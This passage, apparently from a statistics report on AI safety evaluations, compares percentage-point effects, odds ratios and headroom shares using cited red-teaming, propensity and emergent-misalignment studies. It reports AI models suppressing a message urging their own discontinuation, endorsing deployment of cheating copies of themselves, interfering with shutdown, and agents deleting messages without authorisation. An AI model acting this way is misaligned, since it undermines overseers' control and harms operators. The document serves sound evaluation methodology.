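| −4 and −6 | 10.1 and 1.6 | 5.8 | 4.1 (at −5) |

In the second test set, the harm rate rises from 1.8% to 11.9% on half the prompts and from 98.2% to 99.8% on the other half. The average effect is 5.8 percentage points. At the mean log-odds of 0, the shift raises the harm rate from 50% to 88.1%, an effect of 38.1 points. This is more than six times the average effect, and it describes a prompt unlike any in the set.

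The third test set has the same average effect, but its effect at the mean is too small. A reader who saw only the effects at the mean, 38.1 and 4.1, would conclude that the risk factor matters nine times as much in one test set as in the other.

The approximation works well for the first test set, where it predicts 34.1 points. For the second, it wrongly predicts that the factor *lowers* the harm rate by 26 points, because the prompts are too far apart for the curvature at one point to represent the whole curve. Evaluators should compute both figures exactly and use the formula only to understand the direction of the gap between them.

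In some cases, we can predict from the baselines how the average effect compares with the effect at the mean. For a shift of 2, the average effect is at least as large as the effect at the mean if every prompt has a baseline below 7.5%, as in many tests of rare misbehaviour. It is no larger than the effect at the mean if every baseline lies between 7.5% and 63%.

### When the average input does not exist

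An input with every variable at its mean may match nothing in the data, like the "50% pregnant" patient described by Norton and colleagues. Many features of prompts, like pregnancy, are either present or absent. If an evaluator varies 12 conditions and switches each one on in half of the runs, the mean input has 12 half-present conditions. No one can write that prompt and run it to check the effect reported for it.

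The problem also arises with continuous variables, such as height. In *The "Average Man"?*, a technical note for the US Air Force, Daniels (1952) looked for average men among 4,063 flying personnel. He chose ten body measurements that matter for clothing design and counted a man as approximately average on each one if the man's value was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covers roughly the middle 25% to 30% of the group. He then applied the ten tests one after another.

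| Measurement | Men still average on everything so far |
|---|---|
| (Start) | 4,063 |
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

Daniels admits that any definition of "approximately average" is arbitrary, and a wider band would have left some men at the end. But the number remaining would still have dropped quickly. If 27% of prompts are near the middle on each feature and the features are unrelated, about 2% are near the middle on three features and about two in a million on ten.

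Daniels wanted designers to choose a dimension to suit the purpose. A doorway built for a man of average height makes taller men stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of the group walk through upright. In this report's terms, he replaced the mean with a chosen profile.

His finding is a weaker objection to reporting the effect at the mean than it first appears. To count as average, an airman had to be close to the mean on each of the ten measurements. In a logistic model without interactions, a prompt's features affect the harm rate only through their weighted sum, so a prompt that is riskier than average in one respect and safer in another can have the same log-odds as the mean input. The risk factor then has the same effect on both. It therefore matters more whether any real prompts have a baseline near the mean input's than whether any match it on every feature. In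 the test set with log-odds of −4 and +4, no prompt has a baseline near the mean input's.

In *NIMO*, Xu, Negri and Roth (2025) use the effect at the mean in a setting that suits it better. They design a neural network in which each input has a fixed linear coefficient and a correction that depends on the other inputs. The corrections vanish when the other inputs are at their means, so the effect at the mean equals the coefficient. They acknowledge that the effect at the mean may not reflect how much an input matters in highly nonlinear functions without this structure.

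### Typical prompts in a red-teaming study

It can be harder to recognise when a mixed model's harm rate is for a typical prompt, because reports often present that rate simply as a probability. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 people write 726 adversarial prompts in matched pairs, one version with text only and the other with text and an image. They sent the prompts to four models, all since superseded, and 17 annotators rated the harmfulness of the 2,904 responses. The raw harm rate was 35% for text-only prompts and 31% for prompts with images.

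Van Doren and Ford then fitted a logistic mixed model with a random term for each prompt and each annotator. It gave mean log-odds of −1.17 for text-only prompts and −1.86 for prompts with images, which they converted into probabilities of 23.6% and 13.5%. The two formats differ by 4 percentage points in the raw data and by 10 in the converted means.

Their results for each AI model help to explain this. The converted figures below are for a typical prompt.

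| AI model | Converted: text only | Converted: with image | Raw: text only | Raw: with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 2.1% | 30% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 14% | 7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 73.3% | 69.7% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 21.3% | 42.5% | 32% | 45% |

The overall figures of 23.6% and 13.5% come from averaging the four models' log-odds and then converting the result to a probability. Averaging the four models' probabilities instead gives 29.7% and 29.0%, a difference of 0.7 points. The 10-point difference therefore describes a hypothetical AI model whose log-odds are the average of the four real models' log-odds. For one of the real models, Qwen VL Plus, the difference has the opposite sign.

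The converted figures also set the prompt and annotator terms to zero. The prompt terms have a standard deviation of 1.92. For GPT-4o and prompts with images, the harm rate is 2.1% for the typical prompt but 50% for a prompt two standard deviations above it. Prompts like the second raise the raw rate to 8%. Averaging each AI model's harm rate over the estimated spread of prompts and annotators, and then over the four models, gives about 35% for text-only prompts and 30% for prompts with images, which are close to the raw rates.

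The averages also give equal weight to each category of attack strategy, although one category contains 254 prompts and another only 14. The 13.5% figure is therefore an estimate for a mid-range prompt with an image, an even mixture of strategies and a midpoint AI model. It can serve as a fixed point for comparisons within the study, but it is not the share of such prompts that produced harm.

The word "typical" doesn't identify how a figure was calculated, since Hong and colleagues used it for a population average. A report needs to state whether the random terms were averaged over or set to zero.

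### The same advice for different users

A deliberately chosen profile is most useful when the people at greatest risk are a small part of the population. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice on health and personal finance is equally safe for users in different circumstances. For each of eight themes, they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro six questions that anyone might ask. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, and the researchers kept three per level for each theme.

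Another language model, o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for each profile. Each answer stayed the same across these scorings, because the models that wrote the answers were not given the profiles.

| Domain and AI model | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
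| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

In one case, a model answered a question about losing weight without a gym with standard diet advice. The advice scored 5 for a generic user, but only 2 or 3 for a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, because it included regular weighing and eating less.

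Kempermann and colleagues argue that scoring for a generic user assumes an implicit "average user", which hides the risk to vulnerable ones. An explicit average would have a different weakness, since it depends on who uses the service. For GPT-5's financial advice, the average score would be 4.6 if users were split equally among the three vulnerability levels, and 5.6 if 90% had low vulnerability and 5% were at each of the other levels. The score for highly vulnerable users would be 3.2 in both cases, and a regulator could use it without knowing how many users are at each level.

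These are safety scores on a seven-point scale, not harm rates, so the logistic curve does not apply to them. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against human experts, and they warn against relying on the exact values. They also say that three profiles per level are not a representative sample of users.

In a second experiment, they added one, three or five facts about the user to the prompt, so that the models could adapt their answers. They had each set of facts worded in five ways to reduce the influence of any single phrasing. The scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores for a generic user. An evaluator who reports results for "a vulnerable user" should therefore specify which facts about that user are given to the model and which are given only to the judge.

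### Fixing the reference point beforehand

The freedom to choose a reference point is also the main weakness of this approach. With a shift of 2 in log-odds, an evaluator can report an effect of 46 percentage points or one close to zero, depending on the baseline of the chosen input. A developer who wants a reassuring figure can pick a routine request, and a critic can pick a borderline one. In a test with 12 conditions that are each on or off, an evaluator can report the effect of any one condition at 2,048 combinations of the other 11.

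Searching through results also exaggerates effects even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 inputs, the true effect is 10 points on every one, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the largest estimate will be about 19 points and the smallest about 1. An evaluator who picks the input with the largest estimate as the "most revealing" would report nearly double the true effect because of noise.

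Evaluators should fix the reference input before running the test. The plan should give the exact text or settings, the number of runs, any alternative phrasings, and the decision that makes this input relevant. If evaluators want the most common input, the plan can instead give a rule for choosing it, such as using the most frequent type of request in the previous month's logs. Evaluators can also use harsh settings as a stress test, if the report labels them that way.

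Evaluators sometimes discover an important input only after seeing the results. They can then run it again and report the effect from the new runs alone, because the runs that led them to choose it are likely to overstate the effect. They should also report how many inputs they looked at before choosing that one.

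## The case for odds ratios, and comparing models with different baselines

If a risk factor adds the same amount to the log-odds of harm on every prompt, an evaluator can report its odds ratio without choosing a reference prompt. In the 90/10 example, goal conflict has an odds ratio of 7.4 on both ordinary and borderline prompts, although its effect in percentage points is about thirty times larger on borderline prompts.

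This makes odds ratios attractive for comparing AI models, whose baselines can differ widely. In *Propensity Inference*, for example, Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took unsanctioned actions in 4% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 48%. They report the effects of their risk factors on these models as odds ratios and argue for that choice.

### The Propensity Inference study

Each of the study's 11 environments gives an AI model a chance to take one specific unsanctioned action. In one, the model selects Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the model. In another, the model reviews transcripts from copies of itself and can recommend deployment even though the copies cheated on their tasks.

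Almost all of the 12 factors appear in every environment. The researchers call six of them strategic because theories of misalignment predict that these would matter to an AI pursuing its own goals. The other six serve as a comparison.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| Whether that goal conflicts with the humans' goals | Instructions to act independently or consult humans |
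| Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether humans will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant content |
| Whether the unsanctioned act would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether humans can supposedly see its reasoning | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

For each run, they chose each factor's setting at random, independently of the others. They made some settings more common than others, such as goal conflict, which they included in 75% of runs because they expected it to produce more of the rare behaviour they wanted to study. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and the judge classified 132,669 of them (21%) as unsanctioned. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deploying the cheating copies in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, while GPT-5 did nothing unsanctioned in 10 of the 11 environments.

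The separate intercept for each pairing of AI model and environment accounts for these differences in baseline. The researchers ran some pairings far more often than others, so they reweighted the data to count every AI model equally and to give less weight to environments built from the same scenario.

They first asked how much of the behaviour the strategic factors explain. They fitted the logistic model with no factors, with only the strategic ones, with only the non-strategic ones, and with all 12, and measured how well each version predicted the data. Suppose the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 units when added alone and by 50 when added after the non-strategic factors, and all 12 together improve it by 100. The strategic share is the average of 60 and 50, divided by 100, or 55%. For most of the 17 AI models with enough data, this share was between 30% and 70%, and overall it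 was slightly more than half. UK AISI concedes in its summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, that a different selection of factors might have produced a different split.

Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear tendency for strategic factors to matter more or less in more capable models. The factors with the largest effects were goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misaligned actions, and instructions about independence. Whether the unsanctioned act would work made little difference, which they took as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. They also found some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, though individual models varied a lot.

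### The argument for the log-odds scale

Järviniemi and colleagues object to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% both count as four points, though the first is a much larger relative change. The odds ratios for these rises are 5.2 and 1.2. They consider rises from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% roughly equal, because each approximately doubles the odds, and they regard this as a desirable property of odds ratios.

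The last of those four rises, from 96% to 98% harmful responses, is also a fall in harmless responses from 4% to 2%. An odds ratio treats the two descriptions symmetrically, since doubling the odds of harm halves the odds of harmlessness. A ratio of rates does not, because the harm rate rises by about a fiftieth while the harmless rate halves.

Odds ratios also have an advantage when evaluators select transcripts by outcome. Norton and colleagues recommend them for case-control studies, which select subjects this way. Suppose a company runs the 90/10 prompts equally often with and without goal conflict, then keeps every harmful transcript but only one in a hundred harmless ones to save storage. The harm rates among the stored transcripts are 75% without goal conflict and 91% with it, a difference of 16 percentage points instead of the true 6. The odds ratio is unchanged because discarding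 the harmless transcripts multiplies the odds of harm by 100 in both conditions.

### Equal odds ratios can mean unequal harm

The four rises that Järviniemi and colleagues treat as roughly equal would produce very different numbers of extra harmful responses.

| Harm rate before and after | Odds ratio | Percentage-point effect | Extra harmful responses per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2.0 | 1 | 10,000 |
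| 5% to 10% | 2.1 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 33% to 50% | 2.0 | 17 | 170,000 |
| 96% to 98% | 2.0 | 2 | 20,000 |

The third rise would give a company that must review incidents seventeen times as many additional incidents as the first. Someone investigating whether a model responds to threats might reasonably consider the two rises equally informative. So the argument from relative change depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and it doesn't make percentage points the wrong unit for the company.

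Readers are also likely to misinterpret the figure. Järviniemi and colleagues explain in a figure caption that an odds ratio of 2:1 "loosely" corresponds to doubling the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, and UK AISI similarly equates 1.5:1 with a rate about 1.5 times as high. The exact relationship is:

ratio of harm rates = OR / (1 − p + p × OR)

Here OR is the odds ratio and p is the baseline. An odds ratio of 2 multiplies a baseline of 1% by 1.98, so the gloss is accurate for rare behaviour. The multiplier falls to 1.65 at a baseline of 21%, the overall rate in the study's data, to 1.33 at 50%, and to 1.05 at 90%. The gloss cannot hold for Llama 3.3 70B's recommendations to deploy the cheating copies, because a rate of 99.8% cannot double.

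Comparisons between AI models have the same difficulty. If the models' baselines were their overall rates, 4% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a factor with an odds ratio of 1.5 would add about 2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader who saw only "1.5" for both could not tell that the factor would add about five times as many harmful responses in one model as in the other.

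### When the baseline is almost zero

The odds ratio becomes unstable when harm almost never occurs without the factor. In GPU Procurement, an email environment about buying computer chips, the three Claude 4.5 models almost never withheld the message unless there was a goal conflict. The effects of goal conflict on these models are too large to fit on the graph that compares its effects across all 23 models.

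Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld the message in 1,326 of 2,498 runs. About three quarters of the 2,498 runs would have included goal conflict, leaving about 625 without it from which to estimate the baseline rate. If the model withheld the message only in runs with goal conflict, the harm rate in those runs was about 71%. The table shows three possible true values for the baseline rate.

| True baseline | Odds ratio | Percentage-point effect | Chance of no failures in 625 runs |
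|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240 | 70 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2,400 | 71 | 54% |
| 0.01% | 24,000 | 71 | 94% |

The odds ratio changes tenfold from each row to the next, while the percentage-point effect hardly changes. Observing 625 runs without a failure would give an evaluator little basis for choosing between the last two rows, and calculating the odds ratio from the raw counts would require dividing by zero.

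Järviniemi and colleagues avoid an infinite estimate by using a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values chosen beforehand. They call their prior uninformative, but for a factor with two settings, it puts 95% probability on odds ratios between 1/16 and 16. The data would outweigh this prior if both conditions had plenty of failures, but when the baseline is near zero, the reported effect size depends partly on the prior. The evaluator can be confident that the effect is very large, but can't tell whether the odds ratio is 500 or 5,000.

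A very large odds ratio also doesn't mean the behaviour is sinister. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the message. They suggest that a stronger conflict may give a model a good reason to check.

If a model never misbehaves with or without the factor, the data can't determine an odds ratio. All 678 of GPT-5's unsanctioned responses came from one environment, in which the AI compiles a security review and should flag an incorrect automated decision. The other ten environments reveal almost nothing about how any factor changes GPT-5's odds, because a very low intercept fits their data whatever the factor's effect. An odds ratio pooled over all 11 environments therefore mostly reflects that one task, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that some failures on it may come from confusion. An average percentage-point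 effect would count the other ten environments as effects near zero.

### Sharing information between environments

AI evaluations often have sparse data from individual environments. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, propose addressing this with hierarchical Bayesian models. These models treat runs as nested within questions, questions within topics, and so on, and estimate the variation at each level. Järviniemi and colleagues used the software of the same name.

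The main technique is *partial pooling*. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 4 of 10 runs in one environment, but in close to 10% of runs in each of twenty similar environments. Analyzing each environment separately gives an estimate of 40% for the first one. A hierarchical model gives an estimate between 10% and 40%, because ten runs are weak evidence that this environment is so different. If the model had misbehaved in 400 of 1,000 runs, the estimate would stay close to 40%.

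Luettgau and colleagues argue that this keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, whereas analyses that ignore the nesting tend to exaggerate effects. They also recommend fitting several statistical models and comparing how well each one predicts. An evaluator could test whether a factor has the same odds ratio in every environment by checking whether a model with separate effects for each environment predicts better.

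Järviniemi and colleagues held the effects of their factors constant across environments instead of partially pooling them. They describe a more principled alternative, in which an AI model's sensitivity to goal conflict in each environment varies around a general level for that model. A very large sample from GPU Procurement would then count as precise evidence about one environment, not as thousands of pieces of evidence about the general level. They did not adopt this alternative because it would have needed many more environments to give precise answers.

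An evaluator who fits a logistic model can use it to compute an average effect instead of reporting odds ratios.

### Per-prompt and pooled odds ratios

So far, "the odds ratio" has meant the one that applies to each prompt. An evaluator can also add up the results from all the prompts and calculate a single odds ratio from the totals. The two generally differ, even in a perfectly randomised experiment with unlimited data.

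In the 90/10 example, goal conflict multiplies the odds of harm by 7.4 on every prompt. The mean harm rate rises from 2.9% to 8.9%, so the pooled odds rise from 0.030 to 0.098, an odds ratio of only 3.3.

The comparison is unbiased because the same 100 prompts appear in both conditions. The gap arises because the ten borderline prompts produce most of the harm, and their harm rate has limited room to grow, so it rises only 2.7-fold. The ordinary prompts' rate rises about sevenfold, but from such a low level that it adds little to the total. The pooled odds, computed from the averaged rates, therefore mostly reflect the smaller proportional rise.

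Statisticians call this property *non-collapsibility*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates it with a hypothetical drug trial in its guidance for drug companies, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023). Half of the patients test positive for a biological marker and half test negative. The table below adds a last column to the FDA's figures, showing the effects in percentage points.

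| Patients | Success with drug | Success with placebo | Odds ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker-positive | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 | 46.7 |
| Marker-negative | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 | 21.0 |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 | 33.8 |

The difference for everyone, 33.8 points, is the average of the differences in the two halves, apart from rounding. The odds ratio is 8.0 in each half but 4.8 for everyone, so the overall odds ratio is not an average of the two. In the FDA's terms, 8.0 is the conditional effect and 4.8 is the unconditional effect. The FDA accepts either in principle but asks companies to specify in advance which one they intend to estimate. The conditional effect can be more informative for individual patients, but only if the odds ratio is about the same across the groups.

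Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988), in *Models for Longitudinal Data*, give an approximation for the size of the gap. Applied to prompts, it is:

pooled coefficient ≈ per-prompt coefficient / √(1 + 0.346 × V)

The coefficients are the logarithms of the two odds ratios, and V is the variance of the prompts' log-odds. The formula assumes that the log-odds are normally distributed. If all prompts have the same baseline, V is zero and the two odds ratios are equal. In the multimodal red-teaming study by Van Doren and Ford, the prompt terms had a standard deviation of 1.92, so V was about 3.7. A spread of that size would divide the coefficient by about 1.5 and turn a per-prompt odds ratio of 7.4 into a pooled one of about 3.8.

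The next table compares the approximation with the exact answer for the 90/10 example and for three test sets from the discussion of average inputs. Each of those three test sets has half its prompts at one baseline and half at another. The factor always adds 2 to the log-odds, so the per-prompt odds ratio is 7.4.

| Baseline log-odds of the prompts | Approximate pooled odds ratio | Exact pooled odds ratio |
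|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Half at −4, half at −6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Half at −4, half at +4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% at −6, 10% at −1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The approximation is good in the first row and poor in the others, where the prompts are far from a bell curve centred on even odds. In the second row, the gap nearly disappears because harm is rare on every prompt, which makes the odds and the rate almost the same. A low overall rate isn't enough to close the gap, however. In the last row, the mean baseline is only 2.9%, but the pooled odds ratio is less than half the per-prompt one because a few prompts are much riskier than the rest.

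Mixing up the two odds ratios can badly distort a forecast. An evaluator who applied the per-prompt odds ratio of 7.4 to the overall baseline of 2.9% would predict a harm rate of 18.1% with goal conflict, an increase of 15.2 percentage points. The true rate is 8.9%, an increase of 6.0 points.

The gap also explains why odds ratios depend on which variables an evaluator includes in the statistical model. If two evaluators analysed the same runs of the 90/10 prompts, one who included a variable for borderline prompts would report an odds ratio of 7.4, and one who left it out would report 3.3. Both would get an average effect of 6.0 points. Norton and colleagues cite this sensitivity as an important disadvantage of odds ratios.

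*Propensity Inference* reports figures that fall between per-prompt and pooled ones. The separate intercepts account for differences between AI models and environments, and the 12 factors account for some differences between prompts. However, Järviniemi and colleagues also varied details that their main statistical model leaves out, such as how specific the task instructions were. To check the fit, they reran randomly chosen prompts from a few environments until they had 30 runs of each prompt. A logistic model that included the extra details explained about half of the variation that differences between prompts could explain, and in many cases the 12 factors alone explained much less.

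The omitted details probably pull the reported odds ratios towards 1, perhaps by different amounts for different AI models. Suppose the second and third rows of the table were two AI models tested on the same prompts, and the analysis left out the difference between the two halves. Goal conflict would have an odds ratio of 7.1 for one model and 1.3 for the other, even though it shifts the log-odds of both by exactly 2 on every prompt. The finding that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict could be partly an artefact of such omissions. Järviniemi and colleagues regard their comparisons between AI models as inconclusive, partly because the models' rates of unsanctioned behaviour differ so much.

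### Dividing by the room left above the baseline

Evaluators have other ways to correct for unequal baselines. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark for *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to misbehave on unrelated prompts. The risk factor here is the extra training. They tested eight open-weight models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, before and after training on each of 13 datasets.

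They found that some kinds of misbehaviour were common before the extra training and so had less room to increase. They therefore divide each rise by the room above the baseline, which they call headroom:

headroom share = (harm rate after − harm rate before) / (1 − harm rate before)

A headroom share of 0 means no change, and a share of 1 means every response is now harmful. If the training never makes a harmful response harmless, the share is the proportion of previously harmless responses that became harmful. Rises from 50% to 75% and from 90% to 95% both have a headroom share of 0.5.

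The averages over the eight behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma-4-31B had a low average of 0.079 but a share of 0.425 for deception. The tested models' deception rates were 46% to 70% before the extra training, so a share of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of 13 to 23 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues caution readers to interpret the deception scores in light of this limited headroom. They also publish the unadjusted differences, so readers can check how much dividing by the headroom matters.

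Dividing by the headroom has little effect at low baselines. A rise from 1% to 5% is 4 points and about 4% of the headroom. A rise from 50% to 54% is also 4 points but 8% of the headroom, so this measure makes it look twice as important as the rise from 1%. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude from the same two rises that the one from 1% is more important.

Headroom shares also treat increases and decreases differently. A rise can have a share of at most 1, but a fall from 90% to 45% has a share of −4.5. Averaging that fall with four behaviours that each rose by the maximum would give a slightly negative result. This barely affects the benchmark's published averages, because its average falls are tiny, but it would be a serious problem for an evaluator measuring whether safety training reduces common misbehaviour.

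### How the measures can rank models differently

Suppose an evaluator tests three hypothetical AI models with and without goal conflict.

| AI model | Baseline | With goal conflict | Percentage-point effect | Odds ratio | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 5 | **6.3** | 5% |
| B | 30% | 45% | **15** | 1.9 | 21% |
| C | 80% | 88% | 8 | 1.8 | **40%** |

Model A is the most sensitive by odds ratio, B by percentage points, and C by headroom share. Even with only two models, the ranking can depend on the measure. B is more sensitive than A by percentage points and headroom share, but less sensitive by odds ratio. C is more sensitive than B by headroom share, but less sensitive by the other two measures.

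These disagreements can arise only when the baselines differ. If two models have the same baseline, the one with the higher harm rate under goal conflict has the larger effect on all three measures. When two models' harm rates rise by the same number of percentage points, the headroom share is always larger for the model with the higher baseline. For the same rise, the odds ratio is larger for a model whose harm rates are close to 0% or 100% than for one whose rates are near 50%.

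None of the three measures removes the influence of the baseline neutrally, because each relies on a different assumption about what counts as an equal effect at different baselines. With odds ratios, effects are equal if they shift the log-odds by the same amount. With percentage-point effects, they are equal if they add the same number of harmful responses, and with headroom shares, if they turn the same proportion of harmless responses harmful. An evaluator could check which assumption best describes a given risk factor by testing it on prompts with a wide range of baselines and seeing which measure stays roughly constant. But even if the odds ratio were constant, the company reviewing incidents would still need the number of extra harmful responses.

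### Studying causes instead of forecasting harm

Järviniemi and colleagues could reply that most of these objections do not apply to their work, which aimed to explain why models misbehave, not to forecast how often they will. The absolute rates in their environments are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers modified the environments until unsanctioned behaviour appeared.

They illustrate the difference with shutdown. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with its own shutdown less often than earlier models. It may care less about its own survival, or it may just be less willing to interfere with any process that humans have set up. The lower rate fits both explanations, but they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. A more informative experiment would compare how often the model interferes when interference can change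 the outcome and when it can't.

This is a good argument for comparing conditions, but it doesn't favour odds ratios over percentage points, since both compare the same two conditions. An odds ratio has an advantage only if the cause being studied shifts the log-odds by a similar amount in different environments, and the evidence for that is mixed. Goal instructions and goal conflict changed behaviour in the expected direction in 92% of the cases with a clear effect, which suggests a general tendency. But this agreement doesn't favour odds ratios, because an effect on a given prompt has the same direction on every scale. The size of the goal-conflict effect also varied a lot, as the Claude 4.5 models' results in GPU Procurement show.

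Even an accurate measurement of an effect on behaviour may not explain why it occurs. UK AISI notes that if goal conflict makes models delete messages more often, the models might be pursuing their own goals against humans, or the conflict might only draw their attention to the opportunity to delete messages. The odds ratio would be the same in both cases.

The reply also limits how others can use the results, because a developer who wanted to plan for harm would still have to measure the baseline on its own prompts.

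## The case against any single number

The average effect, the effect at a stated input and the odds ratio each summarize a risk factor's effect in one number. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) argue against using a single number for nonlinear models. They are most critical of the average effect, partly because opposite effects can cancel out when averaged.

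Scholbeck and colleagues instead propose dividing the inputs into regions where the effect is fairly uniform and reporting an average for each region, like the separate averages for ordinary and borderline prompts in the 90/10 example. The evaluator in that example already knows which prompts are borderline, but they also want to find regions that aren't known beforehand.

### Finding regions with similar effects

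Their method starts by computing the effect of a finite change for each case, instead of the slope of the curve. In one of their illustrations, extending the slope to a full unit gives an error almost as large as the true change. Slopes are useless for models built from decision trees, because the predictions of these models are flat except where they jump.

The analyst has to choose a size of change that is meaningful to the reader and doesn't require extrapolating beyond the data. For example, an evaluator who has tested conversations of up to 50 turns shouldn't use a fitted model to report the effect of going from 50 to 100.

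A finite change gives the correct total but hides what happens along the way. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a measure of how closely the curve follows a straight line between the start and the end of the change:

linearity = 1 − A/B

Here A is the average squared gap between the curve and that straight line, and B is the average squared gap between the curve and its own mean. They call this a "non-linearity measure", although higher values mean a straighter curve. A value of 1 means the curve is straight. At zero or below, the line fits the curve no better than a constant would.

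Suppose a risk factor has five levels and each step up adds 1 to the log-odds of harm. The table shows two prompts with different baselines.

| Baseline log-odds | Harm rate at the five levels | Total effect (points) | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9% | 11.7 | −0.12 |
| −2 | 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% | 76.2 | 0.99 |

For the second prompt, dividing the total by four gives 19 points per step, which describes every step fairly well. For the first prompt, the same calculation gives 2.9 points per step, but the first step adds 0.4 points and the last adds 7.2. A factor that is either present or absent has only one step, so an evaluator doesn't need an average per step for it.

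Scholbeck and colleagues find the regions with a decision tree. The algorithm searches the effects already computed for all the cases for a feature that separates large effects from small ones. It splits the cases on that feature and repeats the search within each part. Scholbeck and colleagues judge the result by the standard deviation of the effects in a region divided by their mean. In the 90/10 example, this ratio is 2.2 for the whole set and falls to zero in both groups after a split between borderline and ordinary prompts.

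Real data rarely split so cleanly. Scholbeck and colleagues apply the method to a model of Boston house prices, where adding one room per home raises a district's predicted median price by $5,430 on average, with a standard deviation equal to 68% of that average. One region contains 113 districts with smaller homes and fewer residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status". The average effect there is $6,790, with a standard deviation equal to 31% of the average. The effect is more uniform in this region but still far from constant.

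Their confidence intervals can understate the uncertainty in an AI evaluation because they leave out uncertainty in the fitted model. Each interval is based on the standard deviation of the effects in a region divided by the square root of the number of cases, which gives roughly $6,400 to $7,180 for those 113 districts. In the 90/10 example, the interval would have zero width even if the evaluator had run each prompt only twice, because every borderline prompt has the same effect in the model. Bootstrapping whole prompts would include the missing uncertainty.

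Trees are also unstable, so a small change in the data can produce different splits. Scholbeck and colleagues use a type of tree that splits only when a statistical test supports the split, and they suggest setting a minimum number of cases per region.

### Three factors in an agent experiment

Evaluators who set the conditions can use the combinations of settings as regions. Ying and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, did this in *The Missing Boundary*, whose headline result appeared earlier. They gave AI agents multi-step tasks with simulated tools. In one task, an agent is told to sort a mailbox but not to alter, send, archive or delete any message before the operator confirms. An agent *loses control* if it takes an unauthorised action that changes the simulated environment, such as deleting messages. Considering the action, or attempting it and failing, doesn't count.

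Ying and colleagues switched three factors on and off independently:

- **Goal pressure** adds urgency, such as a tight deadline, without changing what the agent may do.
- **Missing constraints** means that, partway through the task, the software replaces the agent's history with a summary that keeps the objective but leaves out the prohibitions.
- **Unsafe opportunity** means that a tool for the forbidden action becomes available, although the agent can still finish the task by permitted means.

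The experiment covered all eight combinations in six domains with five models, with five runs of each, for 1,200 runs in all. The table gives the rate of loss of control for each combination of constraints and opportunity, based on 300 runs per combination.

| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available | Effect of availability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints intact | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3 |
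| Constraints missing | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0 |
| Average | 0% | 32.2% | 32.2 |

The average effect of availability, 32.2 points, lies halfway between 9.3 and 55.0 because the constraints were missing in half of the runs. The researchers chose that share to make the comparison efficient, not because summaries lose constraints half the time in practice. If the constraints were missing in a share *w* of the runs, the average would be 9.3 + 45.7 × *w*.

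The average effect of missing constraints, 22.8 points, depends on the design in the same way. The effect was 45.7 points in the half of the runs where an unsafe action was available and zero in the other half, where the agent could not lose control even if it had forgotten the constraints.

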